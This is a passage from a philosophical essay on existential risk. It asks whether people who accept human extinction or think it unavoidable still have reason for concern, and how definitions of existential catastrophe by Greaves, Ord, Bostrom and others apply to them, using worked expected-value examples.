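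Accidents would be a further difficulty. If nobody aged but each person had a one in 2,000 chance of a fatal accident every year, a final generation of ten billion would shrink to about one person after 46,000 years, much less time than our species has already existed. Someone with this view would have unusually strong reasons to care about existential risk, because no new generation could replace the people a catastrophe killed.

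Another reader turned Leech's argument around by pointing out that extinction would end cruelty and injustice as surely as it would end art, so people who care most about preventing cruelty and injustice have a reason to favour it. Leech asked how many people mainly aim to prevent something bad. The reader replied that people would agree more about what is bad than about what is good, and that the question was how to weigh the two. This seems right. The value of art gives someone who accepts extinction a reason to hesitate, but it may not outweigh what led them to accept it.

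### What if they are wrong?

People who think humanity isn't worth preserving may not be certain. Suppose that someone has a credence, or degree of confidence, of 60 per cent that survival would be somewhat bad, with a value of −10, and 40 per cent that it would be very good, with a value of +100. If extinction counts as 0, the expected value of survival is

0.6 × (−10) + 0.4 × 100 = +34.

This person thinks that humanity's survival would probably be bad, but should still want it. With these values, they would have to be about 91 per cent sure of the gloomy view before the total fell below zero. However, if survival is worth −100 on the gloomy view, the result is

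0.6 × (−100) + 0.4 × 100 = −20.

Doubt can also count against survival for people who are fond of humanity. Someone who thinks survival has a 90 per cent chance of being worth +10 and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −100 gets an expected value of −1.

Extinction can't be undone, so someone who doubts that humanity is worth preserving still has good reason to keep it going if later generations will be free to reconsider the question. But a permanent dictatorship would not open that question to debate, so people might lose the option of ending humanity in the futures where they had most reason to use it.

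A deeper objection to the calculations is that values from rival moral theories may not be comparable. The −10 might come from a theory that counts only suffering, and the +100 from one that also counts happiness and achievement. We can convert miles into kilometres because both measure distance, but these theories may have no common unit. If so, multiplying all the numbers in the first theory by ten would not change how it ranks outcomes or the relative sizes of the differences between them. But it would turn −10 into −100, and so change the person's answer from +34 to −20.

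One response is to rescale each theory's values so that the same amount is at stake on every theory. In this example, survival would be worth −1 on the gloomy theory and +1 on the hopeful one, for an expected value of −0.2. With only two theories and two options, this method always favours whichever theory the person finds more likely, so it ignores their feeling that much more is at stake on the hopeful theory.

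Another approach, raised in the discussion of Leech's essay, is to imagine a parliament where each moral theory has delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, and the delegates can bargain. The gloomy theory would have 60 of the 100 delegates, but they might care more about abolishing factory farms than about extinction, and agree to support survival in return for votes against the farms. This needs no common unit, because each delegate only has to compare priorities within their own theory. But the delegates must have different priorities, and those who cared about extinction above all else would have no reason to trade.

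Leech originally thought that uncertainty between values made the common-cause argument stronger, but no longer thinks this follows. People may also be unsure whether moral properties exist, or whether they ought to maximise anything, and adding more goods to the list doesn't settle either question.

None of these methods determines exactly how much a person's doubts should matter, but the person can worry without knowing that. A juror who voted to convict may think the verdict was probably right and still worry that it was wrong, especially if it can't be appealed.

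### Who has no reason to be concerned?

Even members of the Gaia Liberation Front should worry about an asteroid big enough to kill whales as well as humans. A nihilist who believes that nothing is really good or bad can still love her son and be terrified by a missile warning, though Leech's moral argument may not persuade her.

Someone who thinks humanity isn't worth preserving can still have reason to be concerned about existential risk. To have no reason, they would have to be indifferent to everyone's death and suffering, including their own, and to what happened to any survivors. They would also have to give no weight to what other people want, need nothing that a catastrophe could destroy, and have no doubt that they were right.

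It is much easier to be unconcerned about one way humanity could end than about all of them. Someone sure that humanity's absence would be no loss might have nothing to worry about if humanity died out voluntarily and comfortably, but could still be frightened of a nuclear war.

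## If nothing can be done, is it still a risk?

A fatalist may think humanity is well worth preserving and still see no point in talking about existential risk. Someone who says "nothing can be done" could mean any of three things:

- The catastrophe is certain to happen.
- The catastrophe may or may not happen, but nobody can affect which.
- Somebody could affect whether it happens, but the speaker can't.

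A person who says "the generals will decide, and they won't ask me" means only that they personally can't change the outcome. This isn't strictly fatalism, because the generals still could.

People can also be certain of a disaster without thinking it unavoidable. An engineer may be sure that a bridge will collapse because the council always refuses to pay for repairs, even though it could pay for them tomorrow. The Idle Argument, an ancient Greek puzzle, leaves out this possibility. According to the argument, there is no point in calling a doctor when you are ill, because if you are fated to recover, you will recover whether or not you call one, and if you are fated to die, a doctor won't help. The Stoic philosopher Chrysippus replied that you may be fated to recover because you call the doctor. Similarly, it may already be true that humanity will survive this century, but only because people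 will take precautions.

An outcome can also be settled without anybody knowing what it is. A scratch card is a winner or a loser once it is printed, but its owner still has a chance of winning until she scratches it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, where there is a risk, something must be unknown or have an unknown outcome. So a fatalist who thinks the laws of physics have already fixed humanity's future can still call extinction a risk, as long as they don't know what that future is.

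### Which senses of "risk" survive?

In the most familiar of Hansson's five senses, a risk is an unwanted event that may or may not happen. The event doesn't have to be preventable, so someone who is unsure whether the catastrophe will happen can call it a risk even if they think that no one can influence it, or that only other people can prevent it. They can't call it a risk in this sense if they are certain it will happen.

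When "risk" means a probability, it is easier to call a certainty a risk. A doctor might tell a patient that the risk of passing on a particular gene is 100 per cent. The expected-value sense also allows for certainty, since multiplying an event's badness by a probability of 1 leaves it unchanged. In both senses, the risk of an event is highest when the event is certain, although in the familiar sense there is no longer a risk.

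A fatalist doesn't think anyone can decide whether the catastrophe happens, so for them that can't be a "decision under risk". But other decisions depend on how likely the catastrophe is, such as whether to save for old age. If the fatalist knew that the chance of catastrophe within ten years was 30 per cent, whether to save would be a decision under risk.

A person who is certain of the catastrophe may also be wrong. Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk and Uncertainty*, uses "ignorance" for the state of people who are sure what will happen and so expect no surprises. Gottschalk-Mazouz is describing people who expect business as usual, but the description also fits someone who is sure that humanity is doomed when it isn't. If that person says "It's not a risk, it's a certainty", they are making a factual mistake rather than correcting a misuse of the word "risk".

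### Does a risk need a decision?

The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann called a possible loss a risk if people attribute it to a decision, and a danger if they attribute it to their surroundings. Gottschalk-Mazouz retells one of Luhmann's examples. Before umbrellas existed, people who had to go out were in danger of getting wet. Now that they can take an umbrella, getting wet is a risk of leaving it at home. Taking the umbrella lowers that risk but adds the risk of losing it.

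The same event can be a risk for one person and a danger for another. An accident at a power station is a risk for the company that decided to build the plant and a danger for the neighbours, who had no part in the decision. Luhmann thought this difference explained why neighbours often reject assurances that an accident is very unlikely. People may accept a high risk from their own smoking and still object to a much smaller danger from someone else's factory.

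The philosopher Nicholas Rescher distinguished between taking a risk and facing one. A man who gets into a car with a drunk driver takes a risk, while a woman asleep in a house beside the road may only face one. Both are risks, so the distinction allows for a risk that nobody has chosen and nobody can prevent.

English usage partly supports Luhmann. We say "take a risk" but not "take a danger", and we call a loose boulder above a path dangerous but walking under it risky. Gottschalk-Mazouz objects that people often speak of the risk that a meteor will strike the Earth, and may take for granted that the strike would cause human extinction. They could say that the probability of the strike is 0.01 per year, but nobody would say that "the danger" is 0.01 per year. So "danger" can't simply replace "risk" wherever people have no control.

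### An asteroid that nobody can deflect

Suppose astronomers discover an asteroid large enough to kill everyone, with a 5 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in thirty years. No technology can move it. In Luhmann's terms this is a danger, while in Rescher's terms everyone faces a risk that nobody has taken. A newspaper would probably report a 5 per cent risk of impact, and few readers would think it had misused the word.

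Engineers then build a spacecraft that might push the asteroid aside. NASA did something similar in 2022, when it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small body that circles an asteroid, and shortened the time it takes to complete an orbit by about half an hour. If the engineers' spacecraft has a four-in-five chance of working, the chance of impact could fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent.

Building the spacecraft makes everyone safer, but in Luhmann's terms it turns the asteroid from a danger into a risk for the governments that control the spacecraft. If they postpone the launch to save money and the asteroid hits, people can attribute the disaster to that decision. Luhmann would count their inaction as a decision even if they never discussed the matter, provided it was clear enough what they should have done. For a farmer who has no say in the launch, the asteroid is still a danger.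 In Rescher's terms, the governments would be taking a risk by waiting, and the farmer would be facing it.

Luhmann's distinction helps explain why the farmer would now be angry as well as afraid, but it is a poor way to decide whether the asteroid was a risk all along. The astronomers would want to warn people of the risk before anyone could deflect the asteroid, partly to persuade somebody to build the spacecraft. If the word "risk" applied only once deflection was possible, they couldn't use it while they were seeking money to develop the spacecraft.

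*Reverse-Engineering Risk* argues that risk takes one form in typical, "core" cases and different forms in less typical ones, which could explain why both usages seem reasonable. Perhaps in typical cases, such as smoking or lending money, somebody chooses to accept the chance of a loss. The asteroid would then be a less typical case, with a chance of loss that nobody has chosen to accept.

A fatalist might reply that a risk is worth mentioning only if it affects what people should do. Gottschalk-Mazouz suggests that something is "practically safe" if anything that might go wrong is too unlikely, or would do too little damage, to affect our choices. An asteroid that nobody can deflect doesn't affect choices about deflecting it, but nobody would call the Earth safe. The asteroid would also affect many other choices. Couples might postpone having children, doctors might stockpile painkillers,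 and a student might give up a degree to travel.

The astronomers could also have reason to stop calling the impact a risk. If better measurements showed that the asteroid was certain to hit, and the spacecraft had failed, saying "there is a risk of impact" would badly understate the situation.

### Fear, hope and resignation

Hope requires uncertainty but not control. A woman who has recorded a football match can hope that her team won, even though nobody can change the score now. She can't go on hoping once she learns that it lost. People who couldn't deflect the asteroid could likewise hope that it would miss, unless they became certain that it would hit.

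Being afraid *that* something will happen also seems to require uncertainty. A man running to the station may be afraid that he has missed the last train. Once he sees it leaving without him, he knows he has missed it and is no longer afraid that he has. But someone can be afraid *of* an event he knows is coming, as when a prisoner is terrified on the morning of his execution. We would normally call this dread, and it would be odd to say the prisoner is worried about the risk of being executed.

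Resignation doesn't require certainty, since patients waiting for test results can be resigned to whatever the doctors find. But they must believe that they can't change the result. They must also mind about it, because nobody is resigned to good news.

A fatalist about extinction need not find it acceptable. The fatalist and someone who thinks the world would be better without humans might both say they have "accepted" that humanity will die out, and neither may bother to sign a petition about asteroids. But if astronomers announced that an asteroid expected to wipe out humanity would miss, the fatalist would be overjoyed. The other person might be disappointed, or relieved only for those who would have died.

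Dread of an end that is certain is a form of concern, but on its own it isn't concern about a risk. In practice, some uncertainty usually accompanies it. The prisoner may also fear that the execution will be painful, which is uncertain. Someone who dreads a supposedly certain impact but checks the news every morning for a reprieve is probably not certain.

The date of an inevitable end may also be uncertain. Everyone knows that they will die, but people still buy life insurance because of the risk of dying young. Similarly, someone can be certain that humanity will end one day and still worry about the risk that it will end this century.

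### Does a high risk make action pointless?

Many people who feel hopeless about humanity's future think a catastrophe is very likely, but not certain or beyond anyone's influence. They think that if one danger doesn't destroy us, another soon will. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, Thorstad (2022) examines how such pessimism affects the value of reducing existential risk. The argument, which Thorstad developed further in *High risk, low reward*, starts from a simple model based on work by Ord and Thomas Adamczewski.

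The model has three assumptions. Each century that humanity survives has the same value, v. The risk of an existential catastrophe is the same in every century, r. And every such catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no more value. Humanity has a probability of 1 − r of surviving one century, (1 − r)² of surviving two, and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

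If r is 20 per cent, this comes to 0.8v/0.2 = 4v, the value of only four centuries, which matches Thorstad's figure. If r is 0.1 per cent, it comes to the value of 999 centuries.

Now suppose people can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, without affecting the risk in later centuries. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by fr. If it survives, it gets v for this century and a future worth v(1 − r)/r, which together make v/r. The gain is therefore

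fr × v/r = fv.

In this calculation, the value gained by halving this century's risk doesn't depend on how large the risk is. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving it for this century raises the chance of survival from 80 to 90 per cent and the value of the future from 4v to 4.5v. If the risk is 2 per cent, the value rises from 49v to 49.5v. The gain is 0.5v in both cases because halving a higher risk removes more risk but saves a shorter expected future, and these effects cancel out.

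It may be fairer to compare cuts of the same number of percentage points, since going from 20 per cent to 10 could be much harder than going from 2 to 1. Pessimism about the risk then weakens the case for action, because removing one percentage point is worth 0.05v if the risk is 20 per cent and 0.5v if it is 2 per cent.

Future centuries might also be more valuable than this one, for example because more people are alive and their lives go better. Thorstad considers value growing linearly, which makes the tenth century from now worth ten times as much as this one, and value growing with the square of time, which makes it worth a hundred times as much. The table shows the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth.

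| How the value of a century changes | Risk of 20% per century | Risk of 0.2% per century |
|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Grows in a straight line | 0.5v | 50v |
| Grows with the square of time | 4.5v | 49,950v |

Growth makes precautions more valuable, but much more so for optimists, who expect humanity to be around to enjoy it.

These results don't support fatalism. Even in the simplest version of the model, halving this century's risk is worth half the value of a century of human life, which is a great deal. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has *astronomical* value, far beyond that of work on problems such as poverty. The model allows f to be above zero however high r is, whereas a fatalist would set f at zero.

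The model also helps answer the complaint that only other people can make a difference. Thorstad mentions an action that reduces this century's risk by one trillionth. If a century consists of eight billion people living for a hundred years, a trillionth of it is about ten months of one person's life. That is small, but it might justify an evening's work. Someone who says "I can't affect it" often means that their effect would be tiny, which is a reason to compare it with other uses of their time.

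The value of reducing risk depends heavily on the assumption that risk stays constant. Many pessimists believe instead in what Thorstad calls the "time of perils", a period of high risk followed by lasting safety if humanity survives it. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent a century for two centuries and 0.1 per cent afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth about 16v on Thorstad's formula, compared with 0.1v under constant risk. If the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, the figure falls to about 0.4v, because humanity will probably not survive it. So someone who thinks something will destroy us eventually has less reason to act than someone who thinks we only have to get through a dangerous period, even if they agree about the danger this century. Thorstad doubts that we have good reason to expect risk to fall this way.

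### The "Paradox of Doom"

Even if precautions are worthwhile, people who expect the world to end may be less willing to fund them. In *The Paradox of Doom*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2025) argue that believing in a higher extinction risk makes people more impatient, and so less inclined to invest in anything whose benefits come later, including preventing extinction.

Their model assumes a constant risk M that humanity will go extinct in any given period and a constant risk m, the same at every age, that an individual will die in that period from some other cause. It leaves out every other reason for impatience. A purely selfish person multiplies the value of a benefit one period away by (1 − M)(1 − m), the probability of being alive to enjoy it. This person does not care whether they die alone or along with everyone else.

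If births exactly replace deaths, people who care about their descendants as much as themselves should discount a future benefit for the risk of extinction but not for the risk of their own deaths. Someone in the family will be there to enjoy the benefit unless humanity goes extinct, so the family multiplies the benefit's value by 1 − M. Suppose a forest planted today will be ready to harvest in fifty years. If the extinction risk is 0.2 per cent a year, the family should value the harvest at about 90 per cent of what it would be worth today. If the risk is 2 per cent a year, the figure is about 36 per cent.

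Growiec and Prettner also consider the point of view of a gene. A child carries only about half of each parent's genes, so one newborn doesn't fully make up for one death, and the risk of individual death still causes some impatience. But extinction risk causes impatience in every version of the model. They conclude that learning of a higher extinction risk should increase people's impatience at least as much as learning of a similar increase in their own risk of dying.

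It is less clear that impatience justifies neglecting prevention, because a successful precaution, unlike a forest, makes extinction less likely. If every year has the same value to the family, its calculation has the same form as Thorstad's, with years in place of centuries. Halving this year's extinction risk is then worth half a year, whether that risk is 0.2 per cent or 2 per cent. The incentive does weaken as the danger grows if the precaution removes a fixed number of percentage points. It also weakens if the precaution, like the forest, takes so long to be useful that humanity may be gone by then, as with a telescope that won't find its first asteroid for fifty years.

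Growiec and Prettner allow for an exception. People who believe that a precaution will work can lower their estimate of the risk as they approve it, which makes them more patient again. So the paradox is most likely to affect people who think the danger is high and doubt that anything will reduce it. Convincing them that the danger is even greater could make them less willing to act, while evidence that a particular precaution works might help.

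The paper contains no data on how people behave when they come to expect extinction. Growiec and Prettner propose that the mechanism explains why humanity invests so little in preventing catastrophes. But they also observe that politicians mostly act as if the extinction risk were about zero. People who believe the risk is about zero can't have become impatient because of it, so the mechanism seems better suited to predicting what might happen if they changed their minds.

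In one version of the model, everybody knows when humanity will end. Extinction then adds nothing to people's impatience, however near the date is. A woman who knows that the world will end in exactly forty years has no reason to bring forward a holiday planned for year thirty, apart from the ordinary chance that she will die first. She also has no reason to plant a forest that will take fifty years to grow, but that is because she is certain nobody will harvest it, rather than because of a risk.

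## What do the main definitions imply for people who accept extinction or think it unavoidable?

Whether human extinction counts as an existential catastrophe for these people depends on the definition. Greaves sorts the possible definitions into four types, on which an existential catastrophe is:

- the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life;
- an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value humanity's future would actually have had;
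- an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value of that future;
- an event that destroys humanity's potential.

Most writers on the subject, including Bostrom and Ord, define existential risk in terms of humanity's potential, while Greaves prefers to define it in terms of expected value. For someone who expects humanity's future to be long and good, a war that killed everyone next year would be an existential catastrophe under all four definitions. For people who accept extinction or think it unavoidable, the definitions often lead to different conclusions.

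### Premature extinction

Someone who would welcome the end of humanity can still agree that it was premature. On this definition, they will have to say that some existential catastrophes aren't catastrophes, but technical terms often differ from the ordinary meaning of the words in them.

The fatalist has more trouble with the word "premature" if it means well before humanity would otherwise have to end. If an asteroid that nobody can deflect is certain to kill everyone in 2060, it isn't obvious that humanity would have ended before it had to.

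Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, considers a closely related puzzle. If humanity had only just survived whatever killed it, the same cause would probably have finished it off soon afterwards, so extinction might never seem much of a loss. Jeff McMahan faced the same problem with individual deaths. Suppose a bus kills a young woman as she steps off the kerb. If she hadn't died that day, she might have been so badly injured that she died a few weeks later, which makes her death look like a small loss. McMahan's answer is to imagine that the bus never hit her, while changing as little as possible about her life up to then. Mogensen suggests treating extinction the same way. If an asteroid wiped out humanity in 2060, we would imagine that it never hit. Humanity might then have lasted another million years, so its extinction would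 be premature even if nobody could have prevented it.

This works less well if the cause of extinction has been present throughout human history. Mogensen compares this to the case of someone who dies of an illness they have had for decades, where it is hard to say what their life would have been like without it. A fatalist may think that humans are bound to destroy themselves because they are so aggressive. If we imagine humans without that aggression, we are no longer imagining our own history. Bostrom's version avoids this difficulty because it defines any extinction before technological maturity as premature, even if it was inevitable.

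### The value actually lost

Greaves equates the value of humanity's future with what would be lost if humanity went extinct immediately and painlessly. This includes our effects on other animals, but not the happiness of aliens who never meet us. If the future would have been bad, extinction takes away nothing of value and is not an existential catastrophe.

On this definition, whether extinction is an existential catastrophe depends on how the future would actually have gone. May, for example, expected humans to go on harming animals. If they would instead have reformed, their extinction could be an existential catastrophe even though the forecast was reasonable. So someone who accepts extinction because of a forecast can consistently say that it might be an existential catastrophe while doubting that it would be.

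People who think extinction is unavoidable can also use this definition. An inevitable asteroid impact causes as great a loss as an unlikely one, provided we compare it with a history in which there was no asteroid.

The drawback is that almost anything might turn out to be an existential catastrophe. Greaves imagines helping somebody across the road. The delay slightly changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later this leads to a permanent dictatorship. Helping caused an enormous loss, so by this definition it was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but not necessarily wrong, since it gives nobody a reason to stop helping people across roads. One could avoid this result by counting only reasonably predictable losses, but it may then be simpler to define existential catastrophe by expected value.

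### The expected-value test

Cotton-Barratt and Ord had a different reason for using expected value. They changed their example of a totalitarian world government so that humanity has a slight chance of escape. The takeover still seems to be an existential catastrophe, because we should try to avoid it for all the usual reasons. But calling it one is odd if existential catastrophes have to be permanent and humanity later escapes. On their definition, the takeover is an existential catastrophe because it removes most of the expected value of the future. Losing the chance of escape would be a second existential catastrophe, because it would remove most of the remaining expected value.

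Greaves makes the idea exact. Event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V|C] > a(E[V] − E[V|X]).

E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, and E[V|C] is its expected value if C happens. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity, and a is a large fraction. The left side is how much expected value we lose if C happens, and the right side is a large fraction of what we would lose if X did. So C has to be nearly as bad as painless extinction, or worse. Greaves suggests 90 per cent for a, but thinks 50 per cent would also be reasonable. The calculations below use 0.9, and their other numbers are invented for illustration.

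Someone might give humanity's future an expected value of 100 and extinction a value of 0. If a is 0.9, the threshold for an existential catastrophe is a loss of 0.9 × 100 = 90. Extinction would meet it because it loses 100, and so would a permanent dictatorship that left a future worth 5, because it loses 95. A milder dictatorship that left a future worth 20 would lose only 80, which is below this threshold but would be enough if a were 0.5.

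An event can matter a great deal without meeting the definition of an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives the example of a world government that would remove a 1 per cent risk of extinction but make the future 5 per cent less valuable. The 5 per cent loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe, but it outweighs the benefit of removing the risk.

The test also assumes that humanity's future has an expected value at all. Wilkinson (2026) argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* that our evidence plausibly supports probabilities for which standard expected value theory gives no answer, though a strong enough extension of the theory could supply one.

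### Someone who accepts extinction

Suppose Ruth thinks humanity's future would be bad, and values it at −100 and extinction at 0. Her threshold is 0.9 × (−100 − 0) = −90, so an event is an existential catastrophe if it causes a loss greater than −90, which means a gain of less than 90.

| Event | Expected value if it happens | Loss | Existential catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painless extinction | 0 | −100 | No |
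| A harmless event | −100 | 0 | Yes |
| A great improvement | −20 | −80 | Yes |
| The future becomes twice as bad | −200 | 100 | Yes |

Ruth would agree with the test's results for extinction and for a future that is twice as bad. But she would not call a village fête an existential catastrophe, or an event that removes four fifths of what she thinks is wrong with the future. An event meets the test if it is about as bad as extinction, or worse. Ruth thinks extinction would be a great improvement, so nearly every event is worse by her values and meets the test.

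Changing the scale doesn't help. If Ruth added 1,000 to every score to get rid of the negative numbers, the future would be worth 900 and extinction 1,000, but every loss in the table would stay the same. She could instead divide each loss by the benchmark and count the outcome as an existential catastrophe if the result is more than 0.9. This would correctly exclude the village fête, because 0/−100 is 0. But it would include extinction, the best outcome in the table, because −100/−100 is 1.

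Someone neutral about extinction has a similar problem. If the future and extinction are both worth 0, the threshold is 0, so any loss of value is an existential catastrophe. That includes a stubbed toe but not painless extinction, which causes no loss.

The neutral person might still value a nuclear war that killed everyone at −30, because of the suffering and early deaths. It seems right that the war would pass the test, but it would pass for the same reason as the stubbed toe.

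Some neutral people can't use numbers like these. They may think that adding a happy person to the world makes it neither better nor worse. Mogensen, following the philosopher John Broome, explains why this can't mean that the two outcomes are equally good. Suppose we could add a man whose life would be worth either 5 or 6. If both additions were as good as adding nobody, they would be as good as each other. But the man would be better off with 6 and nobody would be worse off, so that addition would be better. To avoid this contradiction, defenders of neutrality can say that a world with him is neither better than, worse than, nor equal to a world without him. If the same is true of humanity's future and extinction, there may be no difference in value to put on the right side of the test.

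Expected value can still be useful to someone with Ruth's values. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord draws humanity's future as a curve, and the area under it represents total value, which may be negative. If humanity went through the same history 1 per cent faster and ended correspondingly sooner, the total would shrink by about 1 per cent. That would be a loss if the total were positive, but for Ruth it would be a gain, from −100 to about −99. She can get a sensible answer from this framework because it compares two futures directly, without using extinction as a measure of what is terrible.

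### A different benchmark

Greaves warns that the benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction is enormously bad. People who don't think extinction is that bad would probably need another benchmark, and the right one is likely to depend on their reasons. For someone who objects to what humans do to animals, Greaves suggests measuring the scale of a catastrophe by the value of human lives alone.

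Suppose Ruth's −100 consists of 50 for human lives and −150 for harm to animals. The new threshold is then a loss of 0.9 × 50 = 45. Extinction, the fête and the great improvement don't qualify, because none of them loses more than 45. A permanent expansion of factory farming that lowered the total from −100 to −160 would qualify, because it loses 60. So would a dictatorship that left the animals as they were but made human lives so miserable that their value fell from 50 to −20. Ruth could accept all of these results.

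This benchmark is no use to Benatar, who thinks that coming into existence is always a harm, so human lives have no positive value to measure against. Someone with his view could instead choose an event they think terrible, such as a permanent world dictatorship, and call anything nearly as bad an existential catastrophe. Someone neutral about extinction could do the same. But people who chose different benchmarks would mean different things by the term, and might not notice until they disagreed about a case.

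Negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, may not need a new benchmark, although critics often say they must favour human extinction. Mogensen points out that human extinction would end human suffering but not the suffering of other animals. If humans would eventually prevent a great deal of suffering among wild animals, their future could have positive value even for a negative utilitarian, and the ordinary test would work.

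### Someone who thinks extinction unavoidable

Omar, unlike Ruth, values humanity's survival. He assigns survival a value of 1,000 and extinction a value of 0, but he is 99 per cent sure that extinction is coming. The expected value of the future is therefore 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, and an existential catastrophe must lose more than the threshold of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Extinction would lose the whole 10, so it counts. If Omar becomes completely certain of extinction, the expected value is already 0. Extinction then loses 0, which is not more than the threshold of 0, so it does not count as an existential catastrophe.

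The trouble comes from certainty about extinction, because the test does not depend on whether anyone can prevent the event. A fatalist who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent, and thinks nobody can change it, gives the future an expected value of 900. Extinction would lose all 900, which is above the threshold of 810.

These figures leave out the years before the end. If Omar expects extinction in thirty years and values those years at 3, it already fails once he thinks it more than about 97 per cent likely. Painless extinction today would also take away those thirty years, so the benchmark includes a loss that the later extinction would not cause.

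Similarly, suppose that a free future is worth 1,000 and a permanent dictatorship 50. Someone who thinks the dictatorship 1 per cent likely expects a value of 990.5 and would lose 940.5 if it came about, which passes the threshold of about 891. Someone who thinks it 99 per cent likely expects only 59.5 and would lose 9.5, which falls short of the threshold of about 54. The dictatorship is equally bad in both cases, but the second person already expected a future worth little more.

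A different benchmark can't help Omar once he is certain, because a loss of 0 doesn't exceed any positive threshold. He needs different probabilities.

### Whose probabilities, and when?

Greaves uses evidential probabilities, the probabilities that a person's evidence supports, whatever that person believes. If a bad day or a tingle in the little finger made someone despair of humanity's future, that should not count as an existential catastrophe. For the same reason, Omar's certainty that humanity will go extinct doesn't determine whether extinction is an existential catastrophe for him. If his evidence supports only a 60 per cent chance of extinction, the expected value of the future is 400, and extinction is an existential catastrophe for him after all.

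But someone who thinks extinction is unavoidable may have overwhelming evidence. Suppose astronomers announce that an asteroid is certain to hit. If we simply update on this news, expected value collapses when they announce it, so the announcement seems to be the existential catastrophe rather than the impact.

Greaves discusses a similar case in which a dictatorship has secretly made itself permanent while people still reasonably hope to overthrow it. Say that they put the chance of success at 90 per cent, and that the future is worth 100 if they succeed and 0 if they fail. Its expected value is 90. What happens to this figure when we suppose that they discover the truth depends on how we do the supposing:

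- *Conditioning* means ruling out every possibility in which they don't make the discovery. The regime is almost certainly permanent in those that remain, so expected value falls to about 0, and the discovery is an existential catastrophe.
- *Imaging*, in the form Greaves uses, means asking what the discovery would cause. It wouldn't make the regime any stronger, so expected value stays at 90, and the discovery is only bad news about a catastrophe that has already happened.

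Greaves prefers imaging. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities instead. In an online discussion of their report, they explained that they did so to stop discoveries from counting as catastrophes. One reader had complained that if discoveries did count, people should avoid looking into existential risks, in case they learned something that lowered the expected value of the future.

With imaging, the press conference no longer counts as an existential catastrophe, but neither does the impact. By the time the asteroid arrives, everyone has known about it for years, and the expected value of the future already reflects it. Greaves calls this the "problem of old catastrophes". If a permanent dictatorship had taken over in 2010, the takeover wouldn't change the expected value of the future relative to what people knew in 2023, but it would be absurd to conclude that it was never an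 existential catastrophe.

Greaves replies that we can judge an event by the probabilities from before it happened or became settled. If people once had reason to think the chance of such an impact was only one in a million, they expected a future worth almost 1,000. Relative to that, extinction loses almost 1,000, which passes the threshold of 900. The fatalist can therefore say that the impact is an existential catastrophe judged by the probabilities from before anyone knew about it, even if there is no expected value left to lose now.

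A fatalist who thinks that physics fixed everything at the beginning of the universe might object that there was never such a time. This objection fails if the probabilities are evidential, because people can lack evidence about something that is already fixed. It is harder to answer if they are objective chances. If the laws of physics determine the future, the chance of whatever actually happens was always 1 at the level of particles, and expected value never falls. Greaves considers using chances from a less detailed description of the world. In this sense, a fair coin has a one in two chance of landing heads even if its atoms determine how it lands, and President Kennedy could put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even".

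With chances like these, an existential catastrophe happens when expected value falls sharply, whether or not anyone notices. If a collision in space set the asteroid on course for the Earth in 1950, the catastrophe may have happened then, more than a century before anyone died. It is also unclear how detailed the description should be, since biology and political science might give different chances for the same event. Greaves therefore leans towards evidential probabilities, which also seem to suit the fatalist better because the impact itself can then count as the catastrophe.

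### Existential hope

Cotton-Barratt and Ord also define the opposite of an existential catastrophe, an "existential eucatastrophe", as an event that leaves much more expected value than there was before. They give the origin of life as a past example. The term comes from J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. "Existential hope" is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

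For Ruth, extinction would raise expected value from −100 to 0, so it would be an existential eucatastrophe, and the chance of it is a source of existential hope. A sufficiently pessimistic person would also see the origin of life differently. Mogensen quotes Arthur Schopenhauer's opinion that it would have been much better if the Earth had been as lifeless as the Moon.

Omar has no existential hope if he is certain of extinction. If he is only 99 per cent sure, he has a little, because learning that the asteroid would miss would raise expected value from 10 to 1,000. Greaves similarly describes a dictatorship that unexpectedly falls, calling it an existential catastrophe followed by a eucatastrophe.

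### What is humanity's potential?

Convergence Analysis points out that Ord deliberately leaves open how the possible futures determine humanity's potential. Greaves considers three readings of potential: the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, and its expected value if humanity acts as well as it can.

Ruth might value the future at −100 for different reasons. She might think the likely futures are bad but a good one is possible, with a 90 per cent chance of a future worth −200 and a 10 per cent chance of one worth 800. Or she might think every future would be bad, with a 90 per cent chance of −110 and a 10 per cent chance of −10. Both average −100. Suppose also that, in each case, the chance of the better future would rise from 10 to 80 per cent if humanity acted as well as it could.

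| Reading of "potential" | Only the likely futures are bad | Every future is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible future | 800 | −10 |
| Expected value | −100 | −100 |
| Expected value if humanity acts as well as it can | 600 | −30 |

Extinction would replace each of these numbers with 0. If only the likely futures are bad, extinction destroys a potential of 800 on one reading and 600 on another, so Ruth could call it an existential catastrophe and still prefer it to the future she expects. If every future is bad, extinction destroys no valuable potential on any reading.

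Someone could plausibly expect humanity's future to go badly and still think its potential is high. Mogensen notes that Ord writes about "potential, not prophecy", and that pessimists could agree about the potential while predicting that humanity will waste it. An essay from the Sentience Institute argues that before humanity settles the universe, we must make sure the future we would build is worth living in. Even fairly hopeful people may see a large gap between the future they expect and the best one possible. Forethought's *Better futures* describes the view that humanity has a more than 80 per cent chance of surviving this century, but that its future, if it survives, will probably be less than a tenth as good as the best feasible ones.

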